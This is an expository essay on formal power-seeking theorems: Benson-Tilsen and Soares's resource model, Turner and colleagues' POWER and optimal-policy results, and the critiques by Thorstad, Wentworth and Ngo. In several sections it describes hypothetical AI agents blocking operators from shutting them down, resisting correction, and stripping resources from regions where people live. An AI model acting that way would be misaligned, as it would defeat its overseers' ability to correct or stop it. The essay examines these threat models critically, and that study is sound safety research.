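In his 2008 talk, Omohundro said that AI systems will want space, time, free energy and matter because having more of them helps with almost all goals, and that such systems have no particular reason to care whom they hurt in getting these resources. The model replaces these statements with quantities. An agent that doesn't care about a region gives all its states the same value, and an agent that cares a little has a small Δuₕ. The usefulness of the resources is U(b) − u. The model thus gives a sufficient condition that a reader can check for a given agent and universe, which Omohundro's argument did not provide.

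"Almost all goals" remains vague because the theorem applies to one utility function at a time, and the model has no way of counting how many utility functions satisfy the inequality. Benson-Tilsen and Soares interpret the theorem as showing that "most agents" will have a strong incentive to gather resources, but it does not prove this. They come closest to a general result with a "free lunch", their term for a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with. A free lunch is compatible with any plan for the other regions, whatever the agent values there. But they prove only that an agent indifferent to a region with a free lunch has at least one optimal plan that takes resources from that region.

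The step from the realisation claim to the pursuit claim assumes that the agent always finds and carries out the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this makes the agent more or less omniscient, and that their model cannot show when a more limited agent would start to behave this way. They expect that a powerful system that roughly maximises utility would strip a region if it could work out how. That seems reasonable, but the theorem gives no evidence that any particular system roughly maximises utility.

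The agent is also outside the universe it acts on, which makes it awkward to model most of Omohundro's other drives. To represent the agent's death, a modeller has to add a special rule, for example that the agent permanently loses every action that has an effect if certain regions enter certain states. Computing power needs a similar rule, for example that the agent can normally act only once every hundred steps but acts more often if it acquires the right resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call these solutions "somewhat ad hoc". They regard their theorem as a partial confirmation of Omohundro's thesis, but it confirms only the part about resources.

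### Would anyone build such an agent?

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts the theorems but denies that they support the catastrophic pursuit claim. He finds the result about indifferent agents unsurprising, since he himself cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. But he says the argument for AI risk was supposed to cover a wide variety of agents, including those that care about people.

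The theorem covers agents that care to some degree, but Thorstad replies that it shows only that they will make trade-offs. Most people think it is sometimes right to move resources from one place to another. The danger would come from trade-offs extreme enough to disempower humanity permanently, and he finds no argument that these are likely. The agent's weights come from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers, and Thorstad points out that the designers could simply make wₕ large. They could also cap the agent's utility, or have the agent ignore any action that people would probably judge morally catastrophic.

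The Bit Universe suggests that giving the agent a large wₕ, as proposed, would not be enough to protect the people in h. The designers would also have to give it the right utility function for that region. A large wₕ makes the agent care a lot about the number of 1s in h, which may have nothing to do with what the people there want. In the original example, 0 and 1 are both orderly arrangements, and the agent may destroy something valuable when it changes one into the other. Thorstad thinks that a large weight would lead the agent to move resources into h, which doesn't sound like a threat, but he treats 1 as an unspent bit and 0 as a spent one, so turning 0s into 1s looks like restocking the region.

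Thorstad's other proposals are more promising. A limit on how much value the agent can get from the other regions would also limit U(b) − u. If that limit were lower than the agent's loss from harming people, taking resources in a way that harmed them would no longer be worthwhile. The theorem is about unrestricted maximisers, so it does not apply to an agent that refuses to consider some actions.

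Benson-Tilsen and Soares would not be surprised by this, since they say we can avoid the danger either by not building powerful maximisers or by giving them goals that create the right incentives towards the regions where people live. They disagree with Thorstad about how hard that is. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the agent is unlikely to satisfy human preferences, because these are complicated and independent of its own. Thorstad is right that the theorems don't support this claim. The model shows that an agent with the wrong goals would be dangerous if it were powerful enough, but not how likely designers are to build one.

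### Where do resources come from?

Turner had a different objection to the model. He thought it was a big assumption that an agent's utility function depends on "resources", and asked what resources are and why the agent should care about them. Part of this objection is mistaken, because the utility function in the model depends only on the states of the regions, and the agent wants resources for what it can do with them. The model's definition of resources is also broad enough to include technology and the means of space travel, so the theorem isn't limited to energy and matter.

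Even so, the modeller has to decide in advance which things are resources and which actions they make possible. The rules also ensure that having more resources never does any harm, because the agent can always leave a resource unused, and an unused resource has no effect on any region. In reality, a large stockpile might attract thieves or provoke a rival to attack. The model excludes this because what happens in a region depends only on the region's state and on what the agent does and spends there. Some of the convergence is therefore built into the definition of a resource, and the theorem cannot explain why money or energy should have this role.

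An explanation would have to first describe the environment without labelling anything as a resource, then show that some positions in it are useful for many goals. Turner and his colleagues tried this with Markov decision processes, while Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a more abstract framework from decision theory.

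## The theorem that most reward functions favour keeping options open

Turner and colleagues study what optimal agents would do under many different reward functions in an MDP where nothing counts as a resource in advance. Their main finding is that if one action leaves the agent with more options than another, in a sense they define exactly, then at least as many reward functions favour the first action as favour the second. They first posted the paper in 2019 and corrected errors over several revisions. The theorems below come from the version published at NeurIPS in 2021.

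### A choice between shutdown and a hub

An environment with six states is enough to illustrate the theory:

- At the start, the agent can go to shutdown or to a hub.
- Shutdown is permanent.
- From the hub, the agent must go to A, B or C.
- A, B and C are also permanent.

Suppose we know nothing about the agent's goal. We can represent this by drawing each state's reward independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Shutdown then carries no special penalty, and under some of these reward functions it has the highest reward of any state.

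Turner and colleagues describe an agent's options as a set of visit distributions. A visit distribution lists how much time the agent spends in each state if it follows a given policy, with later steps counting for less according to the discount rate γ. An agent that begins at the hub and goes to A spends one step at the hub, with a weight of 1, and every later step in A, with a total weight of γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). An agent that begins in shutdown spends every step there, with a total weight of 1/(1 − γ). The agent therefore has three visit distributions available if it begins at the hub, one if it begins in shutdown, and four if it begins at the start.

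To find the total reward of a policy, we multiply each state's weight by its reward and add up the results. Going from the hub to A is worth

R(hub) + γ/(1 − γ) × R(A),

where R(s) is the reward in state s. The set of visit distributions thus contains everything about the environment that affects the agent's total reward, and we can compare two such sets without knowing what the rewards are.

A visit distribution is dominated if it is never the single best choice under any reward function and discount rate. For example, if the agent could also move back and forth between A and B, alternating between them would never be strictly better than staying in whichever had the higher reward. The theorems can ignore dominated options because removing them never lowers the best total the agent can achieve.

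### POWER

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP, the optimal value V*(s, γ) is the greatest total reward that the agent can get from state s onwards, so it measures how well an agent in that state can achieve one particular goal. POWER is an average of this over the reward functions that the agent might have:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

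where E is the average over the distribution of reward functions.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and collects that reward whatever it does next. If every reward function gave the hub an enormous reward, reaching the hub would be very valuable, but the agent would have no more control over where it went afterwards.

The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result on the same scale as the rewards. The weights on all future steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ is 0.99 and grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Dividing by this sum turns the total future reward into a weighted average reward per step. Without the factor, almost every state would have infinite value for a perfectly farsighted agent, so comparing states would be meaningless.

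In shutdown, the agent receives R(shutdown) at every later step, so its average future reward is R(shutdown). This averages 1/2 over all the reward functions, so the POWER of shutdown is 1/2. At the hub, the agent can choose whichever of A, B and C has the highest reward. The highest of n independent random numbers between 0 and 1 averages n/(n + 1), so the POWER of the hub is 3/4. Neither figure depends on the discount rate.

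The POWER of the start does depend on the discount rate. An agent that cares only about the next step can choose between the rewards of shutdown and the hub, and the higher of the two averages 2/3. A very farsighted agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up, and the best of the four end states averages 4/5.

An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to a state with higher POWER. Going to the hub therefore seeks more POWER than going to shutdown. "Seek" here describes only where an action leads. The agent need not want POWER or have any concept of it, and it will not keep gaining POWER forever. Its POWER falls from 3/4 to 1/2 when it moves from the hub to A, because it has used its choice to get what it wanted.

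Turner and colleagues also prove that reversible steps barely change a farsighted agent's POWER. If the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is only 0.01 at a discount rate of 0.99. Large losses of POWER come from steps that the agent cannot quickly reverse, such as entering shutdown.

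The definition assumes the agent always finds the best policy, which sometimes gives odd results. Someone buying a lottery ticket could in principle choose the winning number, but it would be strange to say they have the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version that uses the policy an agent would actually follow for each goal. By this measure, an agent that chose at random at the hub would have a POWER of 1/2 there, rising to 3/4 as it learned to choose well.

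### Comparison with empowerment

Empowerment, an older measure of an agent's control, comes from information theory. It is the greatest amount of information the agent's actions could carry about what it will observe n steps later. In a world without chance, this is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent could bring about in n steps. If the agent can tell all the states apart, empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, at the hub and 0 at shutdown. By both empowerment and POWER, the agent has more control at the hub.

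Empowerment and POWER can disagree when an early choice restricts a later one. For example, an agent might pass through one of two rooms and then settle permanently in one of two others. In one version, the first room determines the second. In the other, the agent can choose each room separately. Empowerment is the same in both versions because the agent can reach the same number of rooms at each step. But in the first version, the agent may have to give up its favourite first room to reach its favourite second room. With uniform random rewards and a discount rate of 0.5, its POWER is about 0.62, compared with 0.67 when it can choose separately.

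Empowerment also requires the modeller to choose a horizon n. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the result depends on whether n is odd or even, so it never settles as n grows. They accept that empowerment could be adapted to handle these cases, for instance by measuring the agent's influence over whole sequences of states. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), says only that POWER "seems better". POWER is the more natural measure for studying agents that maximise reward, because it measures the rewards they could obtain. Empowerment has the advantage of needing no assumptions about which reward functions are likely.

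### Copies, orbits and "most"

The assumption of uniform random rewards is hard to justify for real agents. If a modeller were certain that only shutdown gave any reward, shutdown would have the highest possible POWER and every optimal agent would go straight there. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that would hold whatever the modeller believed about the agent's goal, so they needed ways to compare options and count goals that did not depend on one distribution.

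The theorem compares sets of options by relabelling states. One set contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. Suppose that an agent going from the start to shutdown spends one step in a corridor between them. Its only option in the corridor is to spend one step there and the rest in shutdown. Swapping the label "corridor" with "hub" and "shutdown" with "A" turns this into one step at the hub and the rest in A, which is one of the options at the hub. The hub's options therefore contain a copy of the corridor's. The hub also offers B and C, which are not part of the copy.

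To count goals, they take a reward function and rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way. The resulting set of reward functions is called the orbit of the original. If the four end states in the example all have different rewards, there are 24 ways to arrange them. The full orbit also includes rearrangements that involve the start and the hub, so it contains 720 reward functions if all six rewards are different. A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, which contains every version of the distribution that relabelling the states can produce.

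As Turner and colleagues use the word, a comparison holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members satisfy it strictly as satisfy the strict reverse. For example, the hub has at least as much POWER as shutdown for "most" distributions if, in every orbit, the members that give the hub strictly more POWER are at least as numerous as those that give shutdown strictly more. Members that give the two equal POWER are not counted.

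This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", since an even split is enough. The theorems therefore give a further condition under which the reverse statement is false, so in at least one orbit, more distributions favour keeping options open than favour the reverse. For example, relabelling the states does not change the distribution of uniform random rewards, so its orbit has only one member, which favours the hub because 3/4 is greater than 1/2.

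Counting each member of an orbit equally is an assumption. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members than others.

### The theorem about POWER

The first theorem compares two states, s and s′. If the options at s contain a copy of the non-dominated options at s′, then at every discount rate, s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions. If s also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, the same claim with s and s′ swapped is false at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. The hub and the corridor satisfy both conditions.

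The original example, without the corridor, does not quite fit the theorem. An agent in shutdown is already where it will stay, while an agent at the hub still has one step to take, so no relabelling makes their visit distributions match. But POWER ignores the present state, so a lemma in the paper's appendix compares only what comes afterwards. From shutdown, the only future is "shutdown for ever", while from the hub it is "A for ever", "B for ever" or "C for ever". Swapping shutdown with A turns the first future into one of the hub's, so the hub has at least as much POWER as shutdown for most distributions at every discount rate.

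Swapping two rewards shows why the theorem is true. A reward function that favours shutdown might give 1 for shutdown, 0.2 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.6 for C. If this is the only possible reward function, POWER is the best average reward the agent can get from then on, so shutdown has a POWER of 1 and the hub has a POWER of 0.6. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and A gives shutdown a POWER of 0.2 and the hub a POWER of 1.

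The same swap works for any distribution D that favours s′. Write φD for the distribution after the swap. Then

POWER(s′) under φD ≤ POWER(s) under D < POWER(s′) under D ≤ POWER(s) under φD.

The strict inequality in the middle is the assumption that D favours s′. The other two hold because, once the labels have been swapped, an agent at s can do anything that an agent at s′ can do. In the numerical example, the chain is 0.2 ≤ 0.6 < 1 ≤ 1. Every vote for s′ therefore has a corresponding vote for s. The swap never turns two different distributions into the same one, so no two votes for s′ correspond to the same vote for s, and s gets at least as many votes as s′.

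The theorem only compares states in pairs. If most reward functions in the orbit favour one state over a second, and most favour the second over a third, the two majorities may contain different functions, so most functions need not rank all three states in that order.

### Which actions are optimal

Sometimes most reward functions favour the move to a state with less POWER. Turner and colleagues prove this with an environment in which a farsighted agent has two moves. The first leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the second to one with a POWER of 2/3, but the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3.

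These numbers arise, for example, if the first move leads to a lay-by and the second leads straight to a junction. At the lay-by, the agent can stay for good or carry on to the junction, and from the junction it can reach two permanent states. The lay-by has more POWER because the agent can reach three permanent states from it instead of two. But an agent whose favourite is one of the two states beyond the junction has no reason to stop at the lay-by first, since that only delays it.

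The example shows a gap between the realisation claim and the pursuit claim. Thorstad's gap depended on agents having several competing goals, but here each agent has a single reward function and maximises it perfectly. The lay-by leaves an agent better placed on average, yet two thirds of agents do best to avoid it. Both can be true because POWER averages how well agents could do, so a large benefit to a few can raise it, while the probability that an action is optimal depends only on how many agents would choose it.

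A second theorem therefore deals with optimal actions directly. Suppose that an agent in state s can take action a or action a′, and that the options it has after choosing a contain a copy of the options it has after choosing a′. Then, at every discount rate:

- a seeks at least as much POWER as a′ for most distributions, provided that the agent cannot return to s after taking a′.
- a is at least as likely as a′ to be optimal for most distributions, provided that the agent can reach the states that follow a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions, or an equivalent one, at s.

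As with the first theorem, if a offers a non-dominated option outside the copy, both reverse statements are false at discount rates strictly between 0 and 1.

The choice between the hub and the corridor meets these conditions. If the corridor is strictly better under some reward function, swapping the rewards of the corridor and the hub, and those of shutdown and A, makes the hub strictly better, because going through it to A now yields exactly what the corridor used to yield. So each reward function that favours the corridor has a partner that favours the hub.

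The condition on other routes prevents the swap from making a third action optimal. If another action at the start led directly to A, moving the highest reward from shutdown to A could make that action optimal instead of going to the hub. Turner and colleagues use the theorem informally to suggest that a robot in a room with a vase would tend not to break the vase immediately, since this would permanently reduce its options.

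In the original example, where the agent can enter shutdown directly, the theorem does not apply, for the same reason as before. But we can calculate the answer. Entering shutdown gives the agent an average future reward of R(shutdown). Entering the hub gives it

(1 − γ) × R(hub) + γ × M,

where M is the highest of the rewards in A, B and C. R(shutdown) is a random number between 0 and 1, so the probability that it exceeds a given number x in that range is 1 − x. R(hub) averages 1/2 and M averages 3/4, so the probability that shutdown is optimal is

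1 − [(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4] = 1/2 − γ/4.

When γ is near 0, the probability that shutdown is optimal is 1/2, because a shortsighted agent compares only the rewards in shutdown and at the hub, and each is equally likely to be higher. The probability falls to 3/8 at γ = 0.5 and approaches 1/4 as γ approaches 1, because shutdown must then have a higher reward than all three end states beyond the hub.

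### Farsighted agents and shutdown

The copy condition in the first two theorems is hard to satisfy because the relabelling has to match every step along the way. Turner and colleagues need a less demanding condition when γ is 1. The agent then maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so any finite number of initial steps makes no difference, and only the share of time it spends in each state in the long run matters. They call these shares a recurrent state distribution. From the start in the example, the agent can choose among four such distributions: all of its time in shutdown, in A, in B or in C.

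Their third theorem compares two sets of long-run patterns, D and D′, that an agent can reach from the same state. It requires that D contain a copy of D′, and that the patterns in D and D′ share no states with any non-dominated pattern available to the agent outside those two sets. Then, for most distributions, an optimal policy is at least as likely to end in D as in D′. The same claim with D and D′ swapped is false if D also contains a non-dominated pattern outside the copy.

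In the example, D contains the patterns for A, B and C, and D′ contains only the pattern for shutdown. Swapping shutdown with A turns D′ into a copy inside D, and there are no other patterns to interfere. D also contains B and C, which are outside the copy, so the reverse statement is false.

We can check the result by counting. Suppose the rewards for the four end states are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Of the 24 possible orders, 6 put the 4 on shutdown, and when γ is near 1 the agent enters shutdown only in those cases. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and A in these 6 orders gives the 6 that put the 4 on A. Swapping with B or with C gives the other 12. Going to the hub is therefore optimal in 18 orders and entering shutdown in 6. In the full orbit of 720 reward functions, the counts are 540 and 180.

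The theorem's proof uses only one of the three swaps, so it guarantees only that at least as many reward functions favour the hub as favour the alternative. Turner and colleagues ask whether an environment that allows a million such swaps must have a stronger tendency than one that allows a single swap, but they don't answer the question. Turner reports a later result that sets a minimum size for the majority and shows that this minimum grows with the power at stake.

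A corollary applies the theorem to any single state in which the agent could stay forever. If the agent could also stay forever in some other state, then for most distributions it is at least as likely to end up elsewhere as in the first state. It may still pass through the first state. For example, a robot may cross the middle of a room many times, even though few reward functions make it optimal to stand there permanently. But an agent cannot leave shutdown, so it can avoid ending up there only by never entering. Optimal policies therefore tend to avoid shutdown altogether.

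Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules of movement but discarding its usual scoring. In one position, a ghost will kill the player if the player moves left, and the game then stays on a "game over" screen for ever. Moving in another direction keeps thousands of long-run patterns available. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few resemble the game's real score.

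They expect the conditions to hold in many environments because space is often regular. If a robot can move among three similar rooms, the patterns available in one room are copies of those in another. Irregular randomness makes exact copies harder to find, and the theorem does not cover options that are only roughly similar. The count also depends on the modeller's choice to represent shutdown as one state, and an objection by Thorstad starts from that choice.

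The third theorem applies only to agents for which γ is exactly 1. POWER changes continuously with γ, so a strict difference in POWER at γ = 1 persists at discount rates close enough to 1. The paper leaves proving the corresponding result for optimal actions to future work. In the example, however, the probability that shutdown is optimal is 1/2 − γ/4 at every discount rate. At γ = 0.99, it is 25.25 per cent.

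### What the paper proves and what it conjectures

The theorems show that, in a finite environment with the right structure, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the action with more options as favour the action with fewer. This replaces Bostrom's "wide range of final goals" with something we can count. It also partly answers Zador's doubt about how common such situations are, because the conditions depend on the layout of the environment and not on a reward chosen to produce the result. But the theorems describe how optimal policies are distributed over reward functions, so a rearrangement that favours the hub does not change what an agent with the original rewards will do.

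The theorems about POWER are a version of the realisation claim from the earlier analysis, and the theorems about optimal actions are a version of the pursuit claim. Inferring what agents will do from these theorems requires assuming that they act optimally. Turner and colleagues point out that trained policies are rarely optimal, and that in most real tasks the agent cannot observe the whole environment, whereas their model assumes it can. They expect their main conclusions to hold in these cases too, but write that the results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

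They also conclude that, if operators plan to deactivate an agent when it misbehaves, agents that maximise average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible." The worked example has no operators, and the agent shuts down only if it chooses to. A modeller can add operators by making inaction lead to shutdown and an attempt to block them lead to the hub. Blocking is then optimal for three quarters of the uniform random reward functions when γ is near 1. The figure stays the same even if the attempt often fails, provided that failure leads only to the shutdown that would have happened anyway. It could change if the operators also penalised resistance, or if they normally switched the agent back on later, since shutdown would then not be permanent.

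Turner and colleagues also conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but none of their theorems shows this. The formula for POWER doesn't include other agents' options, so an agent can gain POWER without taking anything from anyone else. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet understand formally if, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

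Thorstad objects that the paper offers no extended argument for the conjecture. He considers one possible argument, that an agent that wants to keep its options open might take as many resources as it can, both to widen its choices and to stop people from restricting them. He replies, following Gallow, that disempowering people might also close off options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. The argument also would not by itself establish the catastrophic pursuit claim, since an agent could equally seek POWER to benefit humanity or save the whales.

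The dissertation's abstract draws a stronger conclusion than the theorems support. It says they suggest that an agent would very probably resist correction, "since most agent goals conflict with ours". The theorems concern how many reward functions favour keeping options open, but they do not compare those functions with what people want. For the conclusion to apply to a system that someone builds, the system's goal would have to resemble a random draw from an orbit, at least with respect to shutdown. Turner and colleagues are more careful in the 2021 paper. They write that, without other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking, but that we do have some information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to find reward functions that do not encourage harmful power-seeking, but they do not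 prove this.

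## What the proof work corrected, and what its author later rejected

The claims in the 2021 theorems are more cautious than those in Turner's first version. He published the work in stages on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where alignment researchers discuss drafts. Readers' comments there and his revisions show which lessons came from the mathematics and which came from elsewhere.

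### The trade school and the college

Turner first presented the results in a 2019 post, "Seeking Power is Provably Instrumentally Convergent in MDPs". In an early version of their paper, Turner and colleagues concluded that most reinforcement learning agents would be "malign" if they were farsighted and acted optimally in the real world. Many readers took the work to mean that agents head for the states with the most POWER.

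That is false, and Turner corrected it before the end of December 2019 in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. He credited the correction to the alignment researchers Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy. Shah, who later became a co-author of the paper, also suggested the example Turner used to explain the correction.

A student will end up in one of three careers. College leads to two of them and trade school to the third, but a student can also go to college after trade school. This is the same layout as the lay-by and junction in the previous section, with trade school as the lay-by. If students are farsighted and their rewards are drawn uniformly at random, trade school has more POWER than college, but going straight to college is best for two thirds of them.

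Whether most students pass through trade school depends on where they start. If the only way into college were through trade school, all of them would pass through it. If they were already at trade school, two thirds would do best to leave for college, which would lower their POWER. Each school's POWER is the same in all these cases, because POWER measures what an agent can do from a state onwards, not how easily it can get there. The early version of the paper mentions one situation in which an agent should choose the state with the most POWER, namely when it can pick any starting point but doesn't yet know its goal. A student who already knows which career she wants doesn't benefit from the extra option.

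The misreading came from the last theorem in the early paper, which divided the POWER of the starting state among the routes that lead out of it. Each route contributes the share of goals for which it is optimal, multiplied by the average reward it brings in those cases. The student's starting state has a POWER of 3/4 in the farsighted limit, and the two schools divide it as follows:

| First step | POWER of that state | Contribution to the POWER of the start | Share of goals for which it is optimal |
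|---|---|---|---|
| Trade school | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| College | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The theorem was about how much POWER each set of routes contributes. With uniform rewards, a set that contributes 100 times as much as another is at least 50 times as likely to contain an optimal route. The factor of two is there because one set may bring higher rewards than the other when it is optimal. A state's contribution is easy to confuse with its own POWER, but here the schools rank in opposite orders on the two measures. The theorem is also close to circular, as Turner acknowledged, because calculating a route's contribution requires first knowing how often the route is optimal.

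Turner knew of no error in the proofs. The false claim was in the English sentence that people used to summarise them.

The correction needs very little mathematics. One commenter, who had not read the paper, explained the difference with tournaments. POWER is like a player's average result, and the probability of being optimal is like the number of tournaments the player wins. Someone who often comes second can have an excellent average and few wins. Anyone could have made this point about Bostrom's thesis in 2012, since Bostrom also inferred what agents would pursue from what would help them. But Shah and Kosoy saw that Turner's theorem did not connect the two quantities in the way he had thought after he had defined them both, so the definitions were more useful here than the theorem.

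The correction applies to agents that know their environment perfectly and plan without limit. Kosoy suggested that a state with paths to most other states would usually still have them if the agent's model of the environment were slightly wrong or circumstances changed, whereas a direct route might fail. For example, a student who wasn't sure the college would admit her might have reason to keep her place at trade school. Turner agreed with another commenter that gaining power is a good rule of thumb for an agent that can plan only a few steps ahead. So the popular reading may be closer to the truth for limited agents than for the optimal ones in the theorem, although neither Kosoy nor Turner proved this.

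### The counterexample of 2020

Turner still thought he had a good chance of proving a more careful general claim, that an agent starting from a given state tends to move towards states that give it more control over the future. He then spent several hundred hours extending the results and rewriting the paper. In December 2020 he reported that this claim was also false. He retitled his rewritten post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, replacing the original title's "provably" with "often".

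The post gives a counterexample with six states. At the start, the agent can either enter a dead end, where it stays forever, or take a road through two stops. After the second stop, it chooses between two permanent states. On any reasonable understanding of power, the agent has more power at the first stop than in the dead end, because it still has a choice to make.

Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, but high rewards are more common than low ones. The probability that a reward is below x is x², which gives an average of 2/3. The discount rate is 0.12, so the agent is very shortsighted. The average reward per step in the dead end is simply the reward of that state. On the road it is

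0.88 × R(first stop) + 0.1056 × R(second stop) + 0.0144 × M,

where M is the higher of the two permanent rewards. The dead end has a POWER of 2/3, or about 0.67, and the first stop has a POWER of about 0.68.

Turner gives the probability that the dead end is optimal as about 91 per cent, which appears to be a mistake. The probability that the dead end's reward is at least w is 1 − w², so the probability that the dead end is optimal is 1 minus the average of the square of the road's value. That average is about 0.491, which makes the probability about 51 per cent. The counterexample still works, because the action that leads to less POWER is optimal slightly more often than the other.

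The shape of the reward distribution produces this majority. When high rewards are more common than low ones, a single reward is above its average more than half the time (here the median is about 0.71 and the average 0.67). The road's value combines several rewards, so it tends to stay closer to the average, and a single reward exceeds it slightly more than half the time. With uniform rewards the majority disappears, and the dead end is optimal about 49.8 per cent of the time. The majority also disappears if the agent is very farsighted, because the three permanent states are then equally likely to be best and the dead end is optimal only a third of the time.

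In the December 2020 version of the paper, Turner and colleagues generalised from examples of this kind. They proved that the layout of an environment cannot by itself determine which of two actions is more likely to be optimal, because the answer can also depend on how rewards are distributed. They therefore gave up the general claim and proved sufficient conditions instead, which developed into the previous section's theorems about copied options and farsighted agents.

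Turner illustrated the farsighted case with noughts and crosses, using a fixed opponent and random rewards for the final positions. In one position, five of the player's moves end the game at once, and a sixth leaves five other endings open. Each of the ten endings is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the sixth move is optimal for half of all goals and each of the others for only a tenth. A move that leaves more endings open is more likely to be optimal here because each move leads to a separate set of endings and the player cares only about which ending it reaches.

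The 2020 conditions still required every state's reward to come from the same distribution, independently of the others. In July 2021, Turner added a note to the post saying that the theorems no longer needed this assumption. The published version counts rearrangements of a reward function instead.

Nobody was likely to find this counterexample by discussing robots and off switches, because it depends on the difference between a median and an average, and the effect is too small to guess at. That makes it a better example than the college one of a mistake that only the mathematics could correct. But it matters less in practice, because its agent gives almost no weight to anything more than one step ahead, whereas Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments are about agents that plan for the long term. Its main value was to stop Turner from looking for a theorem that doesn't exist and make him state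 the conditions under which a weaker one holds.

The definitions also led Andrew Critch, another co-author, to object to the name. He asked Turner what was converging, since an optimal policy doesn't approach anything over time. Turner switched to "robustly instrumental", meaning useful whatever the goal, but the term didn't catch on and he later abandoned it.

### A world without parts

In LessWrong's annual review, members reassess older posts. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote a long review of Turner's post for the round that covered 2019. He thought Turner had found a "basically-correct notion of 'power'" and had shown that instrumental convergence is very likely under a wide range of conditions. He called the post excellent on that basis alone, but he objected to modelling the world as a Markov decision process.

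In Turner's MDPs, each state is a description of the entire world, and the model contains no information about what the state is made of. Imagine a room with ten lamps, each of which can be on or off. The room has 1,024 possible states, and switching on one lamp moves the agent from one of them to another. Nothing in the bare list of states shows that the other nine lamps stayed as they were, or even that there are lamps. Wentworth listed several things that are hard to express in such a model:

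- resources, which seem central to instrumental convergence
- several agents competing for the same resources, or not competing
- which parts of the world an agent controls and which it cares about
- an action that changes only a small part of the world

He concluded that POWER treats the environment as a black box. It can show that agents converge on an action but does not help explain which features of the world make them do so.

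Wentworth would use a circuit or a Bayesian network instead. A Bayesian network represents the world as many variables, with arrows showing which variables directly influence which others. Some of the variables would be agents' decisions. He thought convergence in this kind of model would come from a bottleneck, where an agent can affect many variables near it but only a few of those affect anything far away.

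Wentworth's example was a real-time strategy game. Players can build, move and destroy units in countless ways, but over a long period the amount of resources each player has matters most, since everything else takes resources to replace. Players with quite different goals for the late game will therefore all compete for the same few resources. He pointed out that this bottleneck is a feature of the game itself, which an analyst could describe without mentioning agents or goals.

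He hoped to use this to repair the argument that a rational agent must have a consistent utility function. The theorems behind that argument usually show that an inconsistent agent wastes something, such as money. Omohundro's traveller, who goes round in circles, wastes time and energy. But these theorems assume that the agent can always use more of whatever it wastes. If a world's structure means that everyone who wants to affect distant things must work through a few variables, control over those variables could serve as the measure of waste, and nobody would have to assume that money is valuable.

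Turner conceded the point, with a small correction. An agent with a constant utility function values every outcome equally, so it has no reason to control the bottleneck or anything else. Turner also defended the theorems by comparing them with the Sylow theorems in algebra, which let mathematicians infer facts about a group's internal structure from the number of elements it has. His own theorems let us infer what is optimal from summary facts about an environment's layout, and he thought them worth having even though we often don't know those facts. He liked that POWER does not depend on how a modeller divides the world into features, but he thought more detailed theories probably should depend on this. Such theories might show which kinds of goals lead agents to seek which kinds of control.

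Benson-Tilsen and Soares divided the world into separate regions, which gave their model some of the structure Wentworth wanted, but they had to specify which things were resources. Turner avoided this by not dividing the world into parts. Wentworth proposed keeping the parts and deriving the resources from them, though his review contains no theorem showing that this works.

Another commenter pointed out that the same theorems could be presented as good news. If keeping options open tends to be optimal, we should expect agents to avoid irreversible changes, which is what we would want from a cautious machine. Turner replied that in an environment that branches like a tree, an agent keeps its options open only for a while, and every policy eventually uses them up. But he agreed that the results shouldn't change anyone's mind too much. The theorems don't establish whether the alarming or the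 reassuring interpretation is right, because that depends on whose options the agent preserves, and the model doesn't represent anyone's options except the agent's.

Turner's model made it easier to ask which features of the world make resources useful, because it was definite enough for Wentworth to list what it left out. A reader could have asked the same question about Bostrom's essay, so Wentworth's criticism did not require Turner's proofs.

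### The argument about the spherical cow

Turner also debated his approach with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, in a comment thread. Turner had claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong convergent instrumental goals. Ngo replied that this depends on how the agent develops. A highly intelligent agent that could make long-term plans but had no goals would probably acquire convergent instrumental goals if developers trained it on a random reward function. If they started with a randomly initialised neural network instead, it would probably get stuck on some mediocre behaviour early in training and never learn to represent goals.

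Turner answered that he had mainly been discussing optimal policies. Ngo thought this focus was the problem. He argued that the best arrangement of neurons for human reproduction would probably have us born knowing an enormous amount, but that this doesn't help predict what people do.

Turner gave three reasons for studying optimal agents anyway:

- Researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably approach the optimal policy, at least in simple settings where the algorithm stores a separate value for each state.
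- Optimal behaviour is easier to analyse than nearly optimal behaviour, so it is the natural place to start.
- Anyone who proposes a design that would be dangerous at the optimum, but safe in practice, owes the rest of us a good explanation of why training will stop short.

Ngo rejected the first reason because almost none of those proofs apply to neural networks. On the second, he said he knew almost nothing about the optimal strategy in the video game StarCraft but could still make useful claims about AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, such as that it is not going to take over the world.

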